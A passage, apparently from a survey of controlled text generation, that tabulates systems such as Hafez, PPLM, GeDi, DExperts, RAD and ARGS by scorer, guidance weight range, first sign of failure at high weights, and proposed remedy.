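A weight chosen for its average score can also leave some users with no control and others with unreadable text, because the average hides differences between openings. At a weight of 5, the sea list's average share in the first section was 67%, but none of the three openings had a share close to that.

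### The cases side by side

Each system has its own scale, so the weights in the table can be compared only within a row. The failure column gives the earliest clear sign in the published examples or measurements, which may not be exactly where the damage begins.

| System | Scorer | Weights | First sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafez | Word lists and word ratings | ±5 for the user's words, sliders for the rest | Metrical lines that make little sense | Adjust the sliders for each poem |
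| Baheti and colleagues' chatbot | Similarity of topic and meaning | Chosen by hand on 12 messages | Content words that do not fit the reply | Rerank a large pool of replies |
| See and colleagues, rare words | Word rarity | −10 to 10, best at 4 | Odd sentences at 7, much lower fluency at 8 | Conditional training |
| See and colleagues, relatedness | Similarity to the user's message | −10 to 13 | Lower ratings for making sense at 5 | None that improved on a weight of 0 |
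| Plain word list, tested by Yang and Klein | Listed or not | 1 to 32, usable only at 4 | Repetition at 8 | Forecast which words will appear later |
| PPLM | Word list, applied through activations | Step sizes up to 0.1 | One listed word over and over at 0.05 | Smaller steps, early stopping |
| DOC | Forecast of whether the passage fits its event | 0 to 10, rising | Narrow, repetitive text above 10 | Return to 0 for each new event |
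| GeDi | Two versions of a small model | 30, or up to 160 in a later test | Repeated phrases at the high setting | Compress the guide's probabilities |
| DExperts | Expert minus anti-expert | 0.9 to 3.2 | Lost content at 2.0 when rewriting | Scale the weight by position |
| Keyword2Text | Similarity to a required word | Fixed at 5 to 20, or rising from 5 | More repetition at a fixed 10 | Raise the weight, then stop at the keyword |
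| Director | Classifier built into the model | 0.8 to 5, by task | Generic or muddled replies | Follow the model's uncertainty, as in *ECO Decoding* |
| RAD, by Deng and Raffel | Reward for non-toxic text | 10 to 300 on GPT-2 Large | Rising perplexity with little further gain above 100 | Lower weight, fewer candidate words |
| ARGS | Reward for preferred replies | 0.5 upwards, 1.5 chosen | Repeated sentence openings at 1.5 | Train the reward model on partial replies |
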